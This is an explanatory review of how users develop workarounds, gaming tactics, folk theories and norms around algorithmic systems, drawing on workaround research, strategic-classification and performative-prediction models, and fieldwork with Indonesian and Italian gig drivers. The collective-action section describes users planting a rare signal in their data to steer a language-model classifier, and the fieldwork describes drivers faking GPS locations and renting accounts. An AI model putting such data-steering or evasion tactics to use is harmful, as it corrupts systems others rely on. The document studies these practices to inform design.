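# How users invent informal workarounds and folk norms around AI systems

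## Workarounds, gaming, folk theories and folk norms

People who regularly use an AI system develop unofficial knowledge about it. Ride-hail drivers trade advice on when to log off, people who post on social media learn to avoid certain words, and office staff find out which box on a form will accept a false entry. This knowledge includes techniques and beliefs about how the software works. Users also hold each other to unwritten rules about which techniques are fair. Much of this is older than AI. Clerks were gaming ordinary databases in the 1980s, and peasants were deceiving tax collectors long before that.

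Users' tricks matter to designers because they can be a sign that the system is set to maximise the wrong thing. Tricks also leave traces in the data designers use to train the next version, so a trick that nobody noticed can change how the system treats everyone else.

### From a goal to a score

Take an invented example, the repairs desk of a city housing office. Tenants phone in, a clerk fills in a form, and software decides which jobs the repair crews do first. The office gets from its goal to that decision in roughly these steps:

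1. Managers want to repair first the homes that most need it. Nobody can read "need" off a database.
2. Designers therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. They settle on the share of jobs that crews finish within five days.
3. That share becomes the objective, meaning the thing they build or train the system to maximise.
4. The software gives each new job a score, based on the entries in the form, and sends crews to the highest scores. It also rates the clerks, by forms completed per hour. Using software to assign, price, rate and discipline work in this way goes by the name of algorithmic management.
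5. The office stores what happens next: the codes clerks chose, the closing times, the jobs that crews refused. Each of these is a feedback signal, a record of user behaviour from which engineers update the system. They retrain the scoring every month and the cycle starts again.

A social media feed follows much the same steps, with clicks and likes as the proxy for how much people value a post. For a chatbot, the proxy may be users' thumbs-up ratings.

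The housing office has made a mistake at step 2. A dripping tap takes an hour to fix and mould takes weeks, so software that maximises the number of jobs closed within five days will send crews to the taps. The software has no bug, but its objective is misspecified, meaning that pursuing it well produces results that the designers, or the people affected, would reject. Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, describes a further problem, which starts when the clerks and tenants react.

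### The dummy code

The form has a mandatory field, "cause of fault", with four options: plumbing, electrical, storm damage and tenant damage. A caller reports black mould and doesn't know what caused it. No option fits, so the clerk picks "storm damage" and types "mould, cause unknown" in the comments box.

This is a workaround, an improvised use of a system that its designers didn't intend, to reach a goal the system blocks or doesn't account for. The clerk and the office both want the repair logged, and the clerk uses the false code to get it into the queue.

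Now suppose that choosing "storm damage" skips three follow-up screens. A second clerk starts choosing it for leaking taps too, although taps already have a suitable code, and gets through more forms per hour without leaving any tenant better off. This is gaming, which means changing a measurement without changing what it is supposed to track. The office's records don't distinguish it from what the first clerk did.

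The staff also tell each other that the software sends crews to storm jobs first. They may well be right, though none of them has seen how the scoring works. An informal explanation like this, true or false, is a folk theory. One clerk saves every form twice because a job saved twice once got a crew the same afternoon. This is a ritual, an action that people keep repeating because they believe it influences a system, without reliable evidence that it does. There is better evidence that the dummy code works, since the clerk can watch the form save.

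The desk also has a folk norm, an unwritten rule that users share and enforce about how people may or should use a system. Staff may use the storm code for mould as long as they put the real cause in the comments, but colleagues stop covering for anyone who uses it for taps. New staff hear this in their first week. The norm separates the workaround from the gaming, which the software cannot do.

The dummy code alone does not prove that the objective is wrong. Adding a fifth option, "unknown", would end the first clerk's workaround without changing the five-day target. But another clerk might enter the same keystrokes in response to the objective, coding mould as storm damage because mould otherwise waits for months.

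They also affect step 5. If 20 real storm jobs and 80 mould jobs carry the storm code in one month, four in five of the records the engineers use to estimate storm repair times are about mould. Storm jobs start to look slow and their scores fall, so a tenant with a hole in the roof waits longer because of a trick clerks invented to help someone else.

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) cites a study of insurance call centres where the software required a full set of customer details before showing a price. Operators typed in dummy data to get a quote, which made the customer records worse.

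Some laboratory evidence also shows how readily people do this. Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025), in *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, gave 15 people three simple data-entry programs and a set of records, some of which did not fit the forms, such as a grade of 105 where the form stopped at 100, or several phone numbers for a single box. The instructions never mentioned workarounds. Participants attempted all but 22 of the 675 records that did not fit. They changed the data to suit the form, used part of the form for something other than its intended purpose, left a note in a comment box, or dropped whatever would not go in. Many combined two of these. Repurposing a field tended to preserve the most information, and dropping data preserved the least.

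Participants formed habits quickly. Counting each participant in each program separately, about 88% responded to a given type of misfit with the same type of workaround every time, and they spent less time on it as they went along. The near-total rate is probably an upper bound, because all the participants had a background in computing or engineering, and people who volunteer to enter records have little reason to abandon one.

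Some participants in the study thought a drop-down box accepted only one value, so they discarded the rest of the data. The designers had made the box editable so that it could hold several values. The participants were working around a limit that existed only in their folk theory of the form, which complicates the idea that a workaround points to a flaw.

### Where the ideas come from

Researchers usually trace the study of workarounds to a 1986 paper by Les Gasser on computing and routine work. According to *A chronology of definitions*, the paper starts from "resource slip", which occurs when the time, technology, money or attention that a task needs falls short or is of the wrong kind. Gasser described three ways in which staff cope. They can fit the work and the computing to each other, for instance by changing a schedule. They can augment, which means doing extra work such as checking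 the output by hand. Or they can work around the system, either by deliberately using the computer in ways its designers did not intend or by avoiding it and getting the job done by other means. In one of Gasser's cases, which Alter retells, engineers knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluid, so they entered the pipes as cold.

Alter reviewed some 300 articles to build a general account of workarounds. Alter defines a workaround as any change people make to a way of working in order to get past what they see as an obstacle to an organisational or personal goal. The process is fairly rational. Someone perceives a need, thinks of possible workarounds, weighs their advantages and disadvantages, including the risk that a monitoring system will catch them, and then picks one or drops the idea. That person then lives with the consequences, some of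 which affect other departments. Cheating counts as a workaround, and Alter's examples include doctors who pick a graver diagnosis because it pays more. Mistakes do not count, because they are unintended, and neither do formal redesign projects.

Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, think this is too broad. They reviewed 84 papers, compared the definitions with the behaviour researchers had described, and proposed a narrower one. In their definition, a workaround is another path to the same goal, used when something blocks the designed path, and it leaves at least part of the block in place. Sabotage doesn't fit this definition, and neither does the doctor's coding, since the designers never offered any path to overbilling.

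The same-goal test is a good first check for telling workarounds from gaming, but it does not settle every case. Alter also mentions social workers at a children's service who, under pressure to meet completion targets, logged some cases as finished while holding them back for further review. They were protecting the children, which was the purpose of the service, but they were also falsifying the number managers used to judge it. That looks like both a workaround and gaming, and it seems better to let an act count as both than to force a choice.

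Workarounds spread between users and sometimes become official. Alter mentions a hospital where interns passed a list of workarounds on to the next intake. The case studies in *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* describe workarounds spreading from one employee to co-workers who see or hear about them, and in some organisations becoming approved procedure. Zaheri and colleagues describe a widely used software modelling tool in which the box for the maximum number of links accepts only whole numbers, so developers began typing -1 to mean "unlimited". The tool's documentation now lists this as a feature.

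A second line of thought comes from the study of peasants. The political scientist James Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village between 1978 and 1980, and his resulting book, *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), made "everyday resistance" a standard term. His *Everyday forms of peasant resistance* lists ordinary tactics such as foot-dragging, false compliance and feigned ignorance, which need little planning and avoid open confrontation.

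The clearest case is the Islamic tithe, a tenth of the harvest, which the provincial authorities had taken over from the villages. In *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, Scott found that farmers left fields unregistered, under-reported their acreage or crop, handed over less than they owed even on the false figures, and gave the state rice that was damp or full of stones. In a local sample, the state received less than a fifth of the grain legally due. Nobody rioted or signed a petition, and most villagers still gave tithe gifts privately to poor relatives and neighbours, which counts against the idea that they only wanted to keep the rice.

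Two of Scott's observations also apply to software. Evasion on this scale depended on shared knowledge of techniques and on neighbours who kept quiet. Once evasion became customary, it created its own expectations about what was permissible, which is close to a definition of a folk norm. Researchers have since often used his vocabulary of resistance to describe gig drivers, but it does not suit every workaround. The clerk with the mould case, for example, is not resisting anyone. Of the papers that Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk reviewed, five tied workarounds to resistance and one argued that workarounds need not involve it. Scott also warned against romanticising these weapons, which rarely do more than slightly reduce exploitation and which officials and landlords use as well.

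Anthropologists and cognitive scientists used the term folk theory before anyone applied it to algorithms. A well-known example is Willett Kempton's 1986 study of home thermostats. Many people treated the dial as a valve and turned it far up to heat the house faster. This doesn't speed up most heating systems, but the house does get warm eventually, so people keep believing the theory. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues applied the idea to social feeds. In 2015 they showed 40 Facebook users which posts the ranking had left out of their feeds, and more than half had not known that their feeds were ranked. A 2016 follow-up collected ten folk theories of how Facebook chose what to show, such as that posts with many likes and comments reach more people. Michael DeVito and colleagues then studied tweets under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, which users had posted in anger at reports that Twitter would begin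 to rank its timeline. Some users held definite views about how the ranking would operate, while others were only convinced in general that an algorithm would ruin Twitter.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of what researchers know about workarounds comes from observing and interviewing people. Among the studies that Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk reviewed, 30 used interviews, 22 used observation, and only one tested a theory of workarounds with survey statistics. Fieldwork is how researchers learn that a practice exists and what it means to the people who do it. In a study of hospital barcode scanners that Alter cites, researchers found nurses' stations where staff had stuck copies of patients' identification barcodes on carts and doorjambs. A computer log from the same ward could contain only successful scans. Observation also provides a check on interviews, since people do not always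 do what they say they do. Neither method is very useful for estimating how common a practice is.

Records can show the size of a change in practice. In the 1980s, payment for hospital care in two New England states changed from being based on the services given to being based on the diagnosis made. The share of strokes given the more serious and better-paid diagnosis rose from 28% to 72%, according to a statistical study that Alter reports. Interviews could not have established the size of that shift, but the figures don't show why it happened. Some doctors may have been cheating, and others may have started to diagnose more carefully once it paid to do so. A worse problem is that a successful workaround looks like ordinary data, so anyone analysing the housing office's files would take the many reports of storm damage as real.

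Researchers need experiments to find causes. The housing office could give half its clerks, chosen at random, a form with an "unknown" option and compare the number of storm codes in the two groups. Any difference beyond chance would be the effect of the missing option. Experiments are usually somewhat unrealistic, though, because people in a laboratory rarely stand to lose a job or a day's pay.

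Formal models involve no observation. The modeller writes down what the system rewards and the drawbacks of each action, assumes something about how people choose, and derives what they will do. Suppose the false code saves a clerk time worth *g*, and a supervisor catches it with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*. A clerk who cares only about the expected payoff will use the code whenever *g* > *pF*. Richer models add strategic users, who act partly to influence what the system does later. The conclusions are only as certain as the assumptions, which here leave out the influence of colleagues who think that coding taps as storms is cheating.

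## Formal models of people who adapt to an algorithm

The clerk in the last section weighed the time a false code saves against the chance of a penalty. Theorists have extended this kind of calculation to cases where designers anticipate the trick, systems retrain on its results, or users plan it together.

Most of this work starts from Goodhart's law, which comes from financial policy. A proxy often works only because nobody has a reason to change it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the number of books in a family's home, which correlates strongly with the children's school performance. If a school started admitting pupils on that basis, parents could buy an attic full of unread books, and the number would no longer predict performance. A company that judged its staff by how many queries they sent to a chatbot would have the same problem.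 Some organisations keep their rules secret for this reason, but Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions.

Calculating how much worse a proxy will get, and who will be harmed, takes a model of what people want and what each option requires of them, which Goodhart's law alone does not provide.

### Paying for one task out of several

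Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who has several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. In a two-task version, the worker puts efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂ into the tasks. The employer sees a noisy measure *x* of the first and nothing of the second, and pays *w* = *β* + *αx*, a fixed wage plus a bonus. How tiring the work is depends only on total effort, *t*₁ + *t*₂. An hour on either task is equally tiring but only the measured one earns a bonus, so any bonus leads a worker who cares only about pay and effort to shift time away from the unmeasured task.

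The employer may therefore do best with no bonus, even if *x* is a good measure and the worker responds strongly to money. This assumes that the worker will make a reasonable effort for flat pay and that the employer needs both tasks. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the bonus on the measured one should be. The employer could also split the job. The housing office could give taps to one crew and mould to another, and set the five-day target only for taps.

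Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper considers a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and teaching writing skills, and to teach whatever was on the test instead. Teachers who do this aren't cheating, and their pupils do get better at the tested skills, so a proxy can fail without any gaming in this report's sense. A footnote in the paper mentions a case that does count as gaming, in which a South Carolina teacher gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989.

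### An exam with a pass mark

Strategic classification models how people game a decision rule. Hardt and colleagues set it up as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule *f* for accepting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change their features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), choosing the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Someone the rule would reject therefore changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the lowest cost of getting it. Jury wants its decisions to be right about people's original features, and has to choose a rule knowing how they will respond.

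Suppose 100 people take an exam, one at each score from 0 to 99, and those with 60 or more are qualified. Anyone can raise their score with tricks that teach them nothing, at one unit of effort per point, and people will spend at most 10 units to pass. With a pass mark of 60, everyone from 50 up passes, including ten unqualified people. Raising the mark to 70 prevents this, because anyone below 60 would need more than 10 units of effort to pass. But qualified people at 60 to 69, who used to pass without tricks, now have to use them to gain between one and ten points.

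| Pass mark | Who passes | Wrong decisions | Average cost to a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 and up | 10 | 0 |
| 65 | 55 and up | 5 | 0.38 |
| 70 | 60 and up | 0 | 1.38 |

The total effort people put into tricks is 55 in every row. Raising the mark only shifts that effort from unqualified people to qualified ones.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the last column the social burden. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about costs, any rule more accurate than the ordinary pass mark also raises this burden. Earlier work had mostly recommended the equivalent of a pass mark of 70. Milli and colleagues argue that an institution should often choose a rule in between. In the exam, a mark of 65 gives half the improvement in accuracy with about a quarter of the burden.

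The burden can also fall unevenly. If a second group, perhaps with less money or time, must spend 2 per point, then at a mark of 70 its members with scores of 60 to 64 would have to spend 12 to 20 to gain something worth 10, so they give up and fail although they are qualified. Milli and colleagues illustrate the problem with American credit scores and show that the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the lender's accuracy improves.

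*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) considers rules that accept people with some probability instead of using a sharp pass mark. In the exam, the chance of passing could rise steadily from zero at 54 to certainty at 66. An extra point would then add a twelfth to the chance, which is worth 0.83 but costs 1, so nobody would buy any. This rule makes three mistakes on average, and qualified people spend nothing on tricks. It would be hard to defend to someone with 62, who has a one in three chance of failing. It is also unstable, because once people stop buying points the designer could do better by going back to a sharp mark at 60.

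Finding the best rule is easy with a single score. Hardt and colleagues prove that with many features and arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does so quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds more results of this kind. Hardt and colleagues also give an efficient method for costs like the price of books, where each state has a price regardless of how a person got there. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, this method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, although the researchers had to assume what each change would cost a spammer.

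In the model, the correct decision depends only on people's original features, so nothing they do in response to a rule can make them more qualified. If the people at 50 had raised their scores by studying, some of the ten decisions the model counts as wrong would have been right.

### Retraining until nothing changes

Designers usually deploy a rule, collect the results and train again, as the housing office does every month. A survey of the topic, *Performative Prediction* (2023), credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the study of this loop in 2020, though economists in the 1950s were already studying whether a public forecast could stay correct once people had reacted to it. A prediction is performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route, which then fills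 up with drivers who follow the advice. Those drivers aren't gaming the app, which is one reason to treat performative prediction as broader than Goodhart's law.

Write *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear after a designer deploys model *θ*, and *L*(*θ*′, *D*(*θ*)) for the error that another model *θ*′ would make on those data. There are two things a designer might want:

- A stable model has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself: no *θ*′ gives a lower *L*(*θ*′, *D*(*θ*)). Retraining it changes nothing.
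- An optimal model has the lowest *L*(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) of all, when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

The exam shows how these differ. The designer starts with a pass mark of 60, later learns who was really qualified, and picks the mark that would have made the fewest mistakes on the recorded scores. Eleven people have a recorded score of 60, ten who bought their way up and one who earned it. Passing them all was ten mistakes and failing them all would have been one, so the designer raises the mark to 61. Now everyone who earned between 51 and 61 has a recorded score of 61. Nine of them are unqualified, so the designer raises the mark again.

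When the pass mark is 65, five unqualified people and six qualified ones cluster at that score. On these records, a pass mark of 66 looks worse because it would reject all eleven, so retraining stops at 65, with five mistakes a round. A pass mark of 70 would produce no mistakes, but this can't be learned from the records because nobody has yet had a reason to raise their score to 70.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable, close-to-optimal model if the error function is well behaved and people's reactions are mild enough. Reactions in the exam are not mild, since a one-point change in the mark changes what many people do. "Optimal" also refers only to the designer's own error. Raising the mark from 65 to 70 would more than triple the burden on qualified people, and a designer who never measures that burden can't notice the increase.

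### Users who plan ahead

The people in the exam face one decision. Someone who opens the same app every day has a reason to think about what today's click will do to tomorrow's feed. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, separate two kinds of user. On seeing a recommendation *Z*, a naive user picks the behaviour *B* that is best right now:

*B* = arg max *U*(*Z*, *B*)

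A strategic user instead picks a whole policy *q*, a way of responding to anything the platform might show, by asking where it will lead:

*q*\* = arg max over *q* of [ min over *μ* of *U*(*p*(*μ*), *q*) ]

Here *μ* is any belief about the user that the platform could settle on in the long run if the user follows *q*, and *p*(*μ*) is what its algorithm recommends given that belief. The minimum means that the user plans for the worst of these beliefs. *U* also subtracts a term for the effort of acting against one's immediate wishes. Unlike the naive policy, the strategic policy depends on the algorithm *p*.

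Cen and colleagues' main example is a film service that recognises only three types of user: horror fans, comedy fans and people who click on anything. As an illustration, a user might like eight of its ten horror films and two of its ten comedies. If they click on whatever they like, the service files them under "anything" and shows them half horror and half comedy, and they like 50% of what they see. If they never click on a comedy, the service takes them for a horror fan and they like about 80%. The service earns money from clicks, so it gains as well. They prove that this happens more generally when the user's and the platform's interests are close enough.

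Suppose the service considers changing its algorithm to drop horror. Its records contain no clicks by this user on any comedy, so it predicts none, but the user would start clicking on the two comedies they had been avoiding. So data that accurately record what the user did under the old algorithm mislead the service about what they would do under a new one. In one of the paper's constructions, a platform expects a filter on toxic content to reduce its payoff, but the filter would raise it.

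A platform's prediction from old data can be about as wrong as possible, even if its model of the user can represent almost any behaviour and the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one. This worst-case result shows that such an algorithm and such a user exist, but it doesn't estimate how common they are. It does mean that platforms can't assume old data will predict the effects of a change just because the change is small.

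Platforms sometimes look for signals users don't deliberately control, such as how long they pause on a post. But users can learn that their pauses are tracked and start to control how they scroll. Cen and colleagues would rather platforms removed the reason for strategic behaviour, for instance by offering a choice of algorithms or a direct way to give feedback.

### Acting together

One person's clicks can reshape their own feed but hardly affect a model trained on millions of people, though a group may be able to influence it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models a case in which a share *α* of users agree on how to alter their own data, and the firm trains on the mixture of altered and unaltered data. The critical mass is the smallest *α* that achieves a given rate of success.

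The group can be very small if it chooses a signal that is rare everywhere else. If a group of freelancers all put an unusual dash in their CVs and list themselves as web developers, almost every CV with the dash comes from the group, so an accurate classifier learns to associate the dash with web developers. If a share *ξ* of ordinary CVs already contains the signal and the classifier is as accurate as possible, the group needs at most *ξ* / (*ξ* + 1 − *S*) of all users to succeed at rate *S*. For a signal found in one CV in a thousand and a 90% success rate, that is about 1% of users.

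The researchers tried this on nearly 30,000 real CVs from a freelance platform, using a language model that tags each CV with skills. Changing both the text and the skill label worked with fewer than 125 CVs, under 0.5% of the training data. But real freelancers may not control their labels. When only people already in the target category changed their text, about a tenth of the category had to take part, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model listed the target skill but did not reliably rank it first. The experiment provides evidence about the learning algorithm but little about organising, because the researchers edited the CVs themselves and their simulated firm never checked for unusual dashes.

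The calculation of whether to join an organised group goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 work on free riders. If joining costs *c*, and people who stay out still get a fraction *γ* of the benefit, a selfish person joins only once the group's success exceeds *c* / (1 − *γ*). With a cost of 0.2 and outsiders getting half the benefit, no selfish person joins until success passes 0.4, after which everyone wants to join.

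Later work has mostly made collective action look harder. According to *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that is close to 100% effective alone can fall to nearly 25% when another group acts at the same time. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gives part of the theory, in which groups with overlapping signals strengthen each other if they push towards the same label and weaken each other otherwise. *Sync or Sink* (2025) accounts for members who carry out the plan imperfectly, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers firms that train with differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit the influence of any single record. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on success that each group can compute with only partial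 knowledge of the others' plans, which is closer to a real group's situation.

Drivers can also act together against a pricing rule that doesn't learn. In 2019, drivers for the American food delivery company DoorDash began urging each other to decline any order that paid under $7. They had noticed that declined orders seemed to be offered to other drivers for slightly more. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) turns this folk theory into a model. An order starts at $4, goes to a random idle driver, and gains 25 cents each time someone declines it, so it takes 12 refusals to reach $7. A member of the campaign gets the order only if the first 13 offers all go to members. The chance of that is about 1 in 8,000 if half of the idle drivers are members, and about 1 in 4 if nine in ten are. Otherwise a non-member takes the order, often for more than $4 because members have already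 declined it.

In the model, the campaign always raises average earnings across all drivers, but who gains depends on how many drivers are idle. When drivers are scarce, a driver who declines an order is offered it again at a higher price, and the paper calculates that members earn $6 an hour more than non-members. When there are too many drivers, members may wait while others take the improved orders. Oversupply is common in gig work, so Sigg and colleagues suggest that members work in shifts to reduce it. Their model doesn't include how the company might respond, such as by sending fewer offers to drivers who decline often.

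### Where the assumptions fail

Most work on strategic classification assumes that people know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) instead assumes that they estimate it from examples, such as other people's results. Keeping the rule secret can then make the designer's decisions less accurate. If the exam's pass mark rises from 60 to 70 without an announcement, a qualified person with 65 will think they have already passed, do nothing to raise their score, and fail. The designer chose 70 on the assumption that this person would raise their score to reach it.

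Cen and colleagues likewise assume that users fully know the algorithm. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and expect imperfect knowledge to make matters worse, but leave the proof to others. A follow-up, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), replaces the real algorithm in the user's calculation with whatever the user believes it to be, an idea the team tested with a custom music player. This is a big improvement because the theory now covers false folk theories. Even the clerk who saves every form twice may be behaving optimally given a mistaken belief about the algorithm. However, analysts can't predict behaviour from the software alone and have to find out what users believe. The model also holds those beliefs fixed, although real users revise theirs.

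People may not calculate this carefully anyway. Milli and colleagues say outright that individuals are unlikely to play the best response in practice.

People are not purely selfish either. The 2023 paper on collective action allows for this, since a group in its model may alter its data to help vulnerable people get a better result. People may also follow folk norms against gaming the algorithm. A modeller can represent a parent who thinks buying an attic of books is cheating by assigning that parent a very high cost for doing it. But the theory can't determine how many such parents there are, and the best rule may depend on that number. Suppose that half the people at every score in the exam refuse to buy points on principle. A pass mark of 60 then wrongly passes five unqualified people, while a mark of 70 wrongly fails five qualified people, all of whom refused to cheat. Raising the mark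 no longer improves accuracy, and if more than half refuse, it reduces accuracy.

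## Fieldwork among gig drivers and couriers

The models in the last section are built on assumptions about what people know about a system, what they want from it and which tricks they refuse to use. Fieldworkers try to learn these things by riding on the back of motorbikes, reading drivers' chat groups and sometimes taking the job themselves. Gig drivers and couriers are good people to ask because software assigns most of their work, many of them have tried to work out how, and they have time to talk while they wait for orders.

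### How the apps steer drivers

Ride-hailing and delivery companies mostly treat drivers as independent contractors, so they don't set fixed hours or assign supervisors. They manage drivers through the app instead.

*Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, by Cameron and Rahman, describes how a large ride-hailing company, which they call RideHail, assigned rides and rated drivers. When a passenger requested a ride, the software chose a driver by distance, type of vehicle, customer ratings, and how often each driver accepted and cancelled rides. Drivers could decline a ride, but this lowered their acceptance rate and their chances of good work later. The app did not show drivers the passenger's destination before pickup. Passengers rated drivers from one to five stars after each ride, and the company averaged each driver's last 500 ratings. Drivers with a low average could lose their accounts,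 while those with a high average paid lower commissions and got cheaper fuel. One star instead of five lowers an average of 500 ratings by less than 0.01 but an average of 20 by 0.2, so a single bad rating hurts a new driver much more.

Gojek, Indonesia's largest ride-hailing company, added a points system for its motorcycle drivers. According to Mustika and Savirani's *‘Ghost Accounts,’ ‘Joki Accounts’ and ‘Account Therapy’* (2021), drivers got one point for carrying a passenger, two for delivering food and three for delivering a parcel, and earned a bonus once they had enough points. Gojek also suspended drivers for half an hour if they refused two orders within an hour. As it cut the rate per kilometre, drivers came to depend more on the bonus.

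Food delivery companies can also ration working hours. According to Bonini and Treré's *Algorithms of Resistance* (2024), Deliveroo sorted its Italian couriers into three bands until November 2020. The top band could book shifts from 11 a.m. on Mondays, the second from 3 p.m. and the third from 5 p.m. Couriers said missing a busy weekend lowered their score, which left them with worse shifts and made the score hard to raise again.

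All these numbers are proxies for something like reliable service. They leave a lot out. For example, a courier who refuses an order because the road has flooded has the same record as one who doesn't feel like going.

People are also involved in some of the decisions, so when drivers attribute a decision to "the algorithm", a person may have made it. Bonini and Treré reproduce a chat in which an Italian courier for the Spanish company Glovo objects to a 94-kilogram order of bottled water. A human dispatcher offers her a bonus, then asks whether she wants the order reassigned.

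### Account therapy

Mustika and Savirani studied Gojek drivers in Yogyakarta, a university city in Java, before the COVID-19 pandemic and again in July and August 2020. They interviewed drivers alone and in groups and talked to others while riding as passengers. Mustika also joined an open Telegram group where more than 28,000 members from around Indonesia exchanged tips.

The drivers sorted accounts into three classes. A *gacor* account gets orders easily, with short waits between them. An *anyep* ("cold") account gets fewer, and a *gagu* ("mute") account hardly any. The drivers came up with these classes themselves, although Gojek did rank accounts. They had many theories about why an account went cold. Some blamed their own pickiness, an old phone with too little memory or the number of new drivers. One woman, whose account cooled during the pandemic, guessed that Gojek was favouring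 men. Another driver could not explain why his account had changed class, since his ratings had stayed good and he had never refused an order.

Drivers with a bad account could pay for "account therapy". The therapist, usually an experienced driver, took over the client's account and phone for about a week, accepted orders and freed up memory on the phone. One therapist, who had started by studying his own failing account, charged 250,000 rupiah ($18) plus a share of the week's earnings.

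Therapy may well work. Gojek's ranking took account of refusals, so accepting every order for a week should help an account that was getting few orders because its owner had refused too many. The drivers' evidence is fairly weak, though, because people go to a therapist when their account is doing unusually badly, and some of those accounts would have recovered anyway. The treatment also combines several changes, so a therapist can't tell which of them helped. If clearing the memory does nothing, the ritual survives because therapists perform it alongside something that works.

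Prices are slightly better evidence. One driver bought a quiet account for 1.6 million rupiah ($115), gave it "therapy" and sold it for 3 million ($215). Buyers probably wouldn't keep paying nearly double for *gacor* accounts if the advantage vanished within days.

Therapy is a strange sort of gaming because the therapist does what Gojek wants drivers to do, using the owner's account to carry real passengers and take orders that other drivers avoid. An owner who did this personally would just be following the incentives. But the account's record is supposed to show how reliable its owner is, and the owner has spent the week doing something else.

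Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022) describes a Jakarta driver called Kejo who used the name "account therapy" for nearly the opposite method. He was getting mostly food deliveries, which were hard to keep up with in the rainy season. He noticed that the app seemed to learn from which jobs a driver accepted, so he refused all food orders and held out for passengers. He went a week without work before passenger orders came.

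Kejo was a strategic user, like the film fan in the last section who never clicked on a comedy, but his strategy cost him much more. By 2022 he was earning at most 300,000 rupiah ($21) a day. At that rate, a week without work costs up to 2.1 million rupiah, nearly half the monthly minimum wage in Jakarta. His explanation is plausible, but he had no other account to compare his with, and the weather or a rise in demand for rides could have caused the change.

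Bonini and Treré report that a group of couriers in Turin met regularly, with a lawyer as organiser, to test how delivery apps assign orders. In each test they changed one thing, such as the distance from the restaurant, the courier's score or the time of the shift. This is a much better method than asking around, though the couriers could not control how many orders came in or how many rivals were nearby.

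### Ghost accounts and rented accounts

Gojek drivers also use unofficial apps, which they call *tuyul*, after a spirit in Indonesian folklore that steals money for its master. Some of these apps only enlarge the text on the screen. Others accept jobs automatically, a feature that Gojek later added to its own app. The most popular ones report a false location. They let a driver who is resting at home appear to be working, which brings bonuses sooner and avoids the penalty for inactivity. They also let a driver appear to be waiting in a busy area without joining the crowd there. Mustika and Savirani translate the drivers' term for this as "ghost accounts".

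The location-faking apps had more than half a million downloads, according to the Pulitzer Center. This figure is one of the few clues to how common the practice is, but it isn't a count of drivers. Drivers download a new version when Gojek detects the old one, so one person may account for several downloads, and some people will have tried an app once and given up.

In 2019 Gojek began a campaign under the hashtag #HapusTuyul ("get rid of *tuyul*"), telling drivers who had a fake app on their phones to uninstall it. Those who had not done so after seven days would lose their bonuses, and after another 21 days Gojek would close their accounts. Developers responded with versions that were harder to detect, and Gojek responded by improving its detection.

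Other drivers broke the rule of one account per person. They called the extra one a *joki* account, and some rented or bought it from another driver. A driver identified as BA switched on two accounts while waiting, then turned one off as soon as the other received an order. Working from dawn until ten at night, he could make 700,000 rupiah ($50) a day, almost double his income from one account. Another driver, Ms S, started using a second account when orders fell during the pandemic. Gojek was then paying a daily bonus of 65,000 rupiah per account, and she collected it on both.

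Accounts rented for 600,000 rupiah ($43) a month, including the green jacket and helmet. Customers included students who wanted temporary work and people without the Yogyakarta identity card that Gojek required of drivers there. BA, who also traded in accounts, said that selling one a month brought in as much as reaching the daily target on 28 days. Most of these figures come from him and the other dealers, who have a reason to make accounts sound profitable.

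Gojek responded by making drivers pass a facial recognition check before starting work. Some got past it, often by arrangement with the account's original owner. Others couldn't, including one who could no longer use his three accounts. The check probably did make the account trade harder, but interviews with people still in the trade are a poor way to find out how many had left.

### Local knowledge

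In *Seeing like a driver*, Qadri and D'Ignazio (2022) compare ride-hailing platforms' picture of Jakarta, which is abstract and built for algorithms, with drivers' pictures, which come from experience and relationships with other people. Qadri and D'Ignazio argue that these pictures both conflict with and complement each other, and that drivers repair and reinforce the platforms' picture as well as resist it.

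A platform's information can leave out costs such as parking fees. Drivers who picked up food at some Jakarta malls had to pay for parking themselves. Pulitzer Center reports that, after drivers campaigned about this, Gojek began charging customers the fee at certain malls and offices, and paying drivers a little to report which malls charge and how much.

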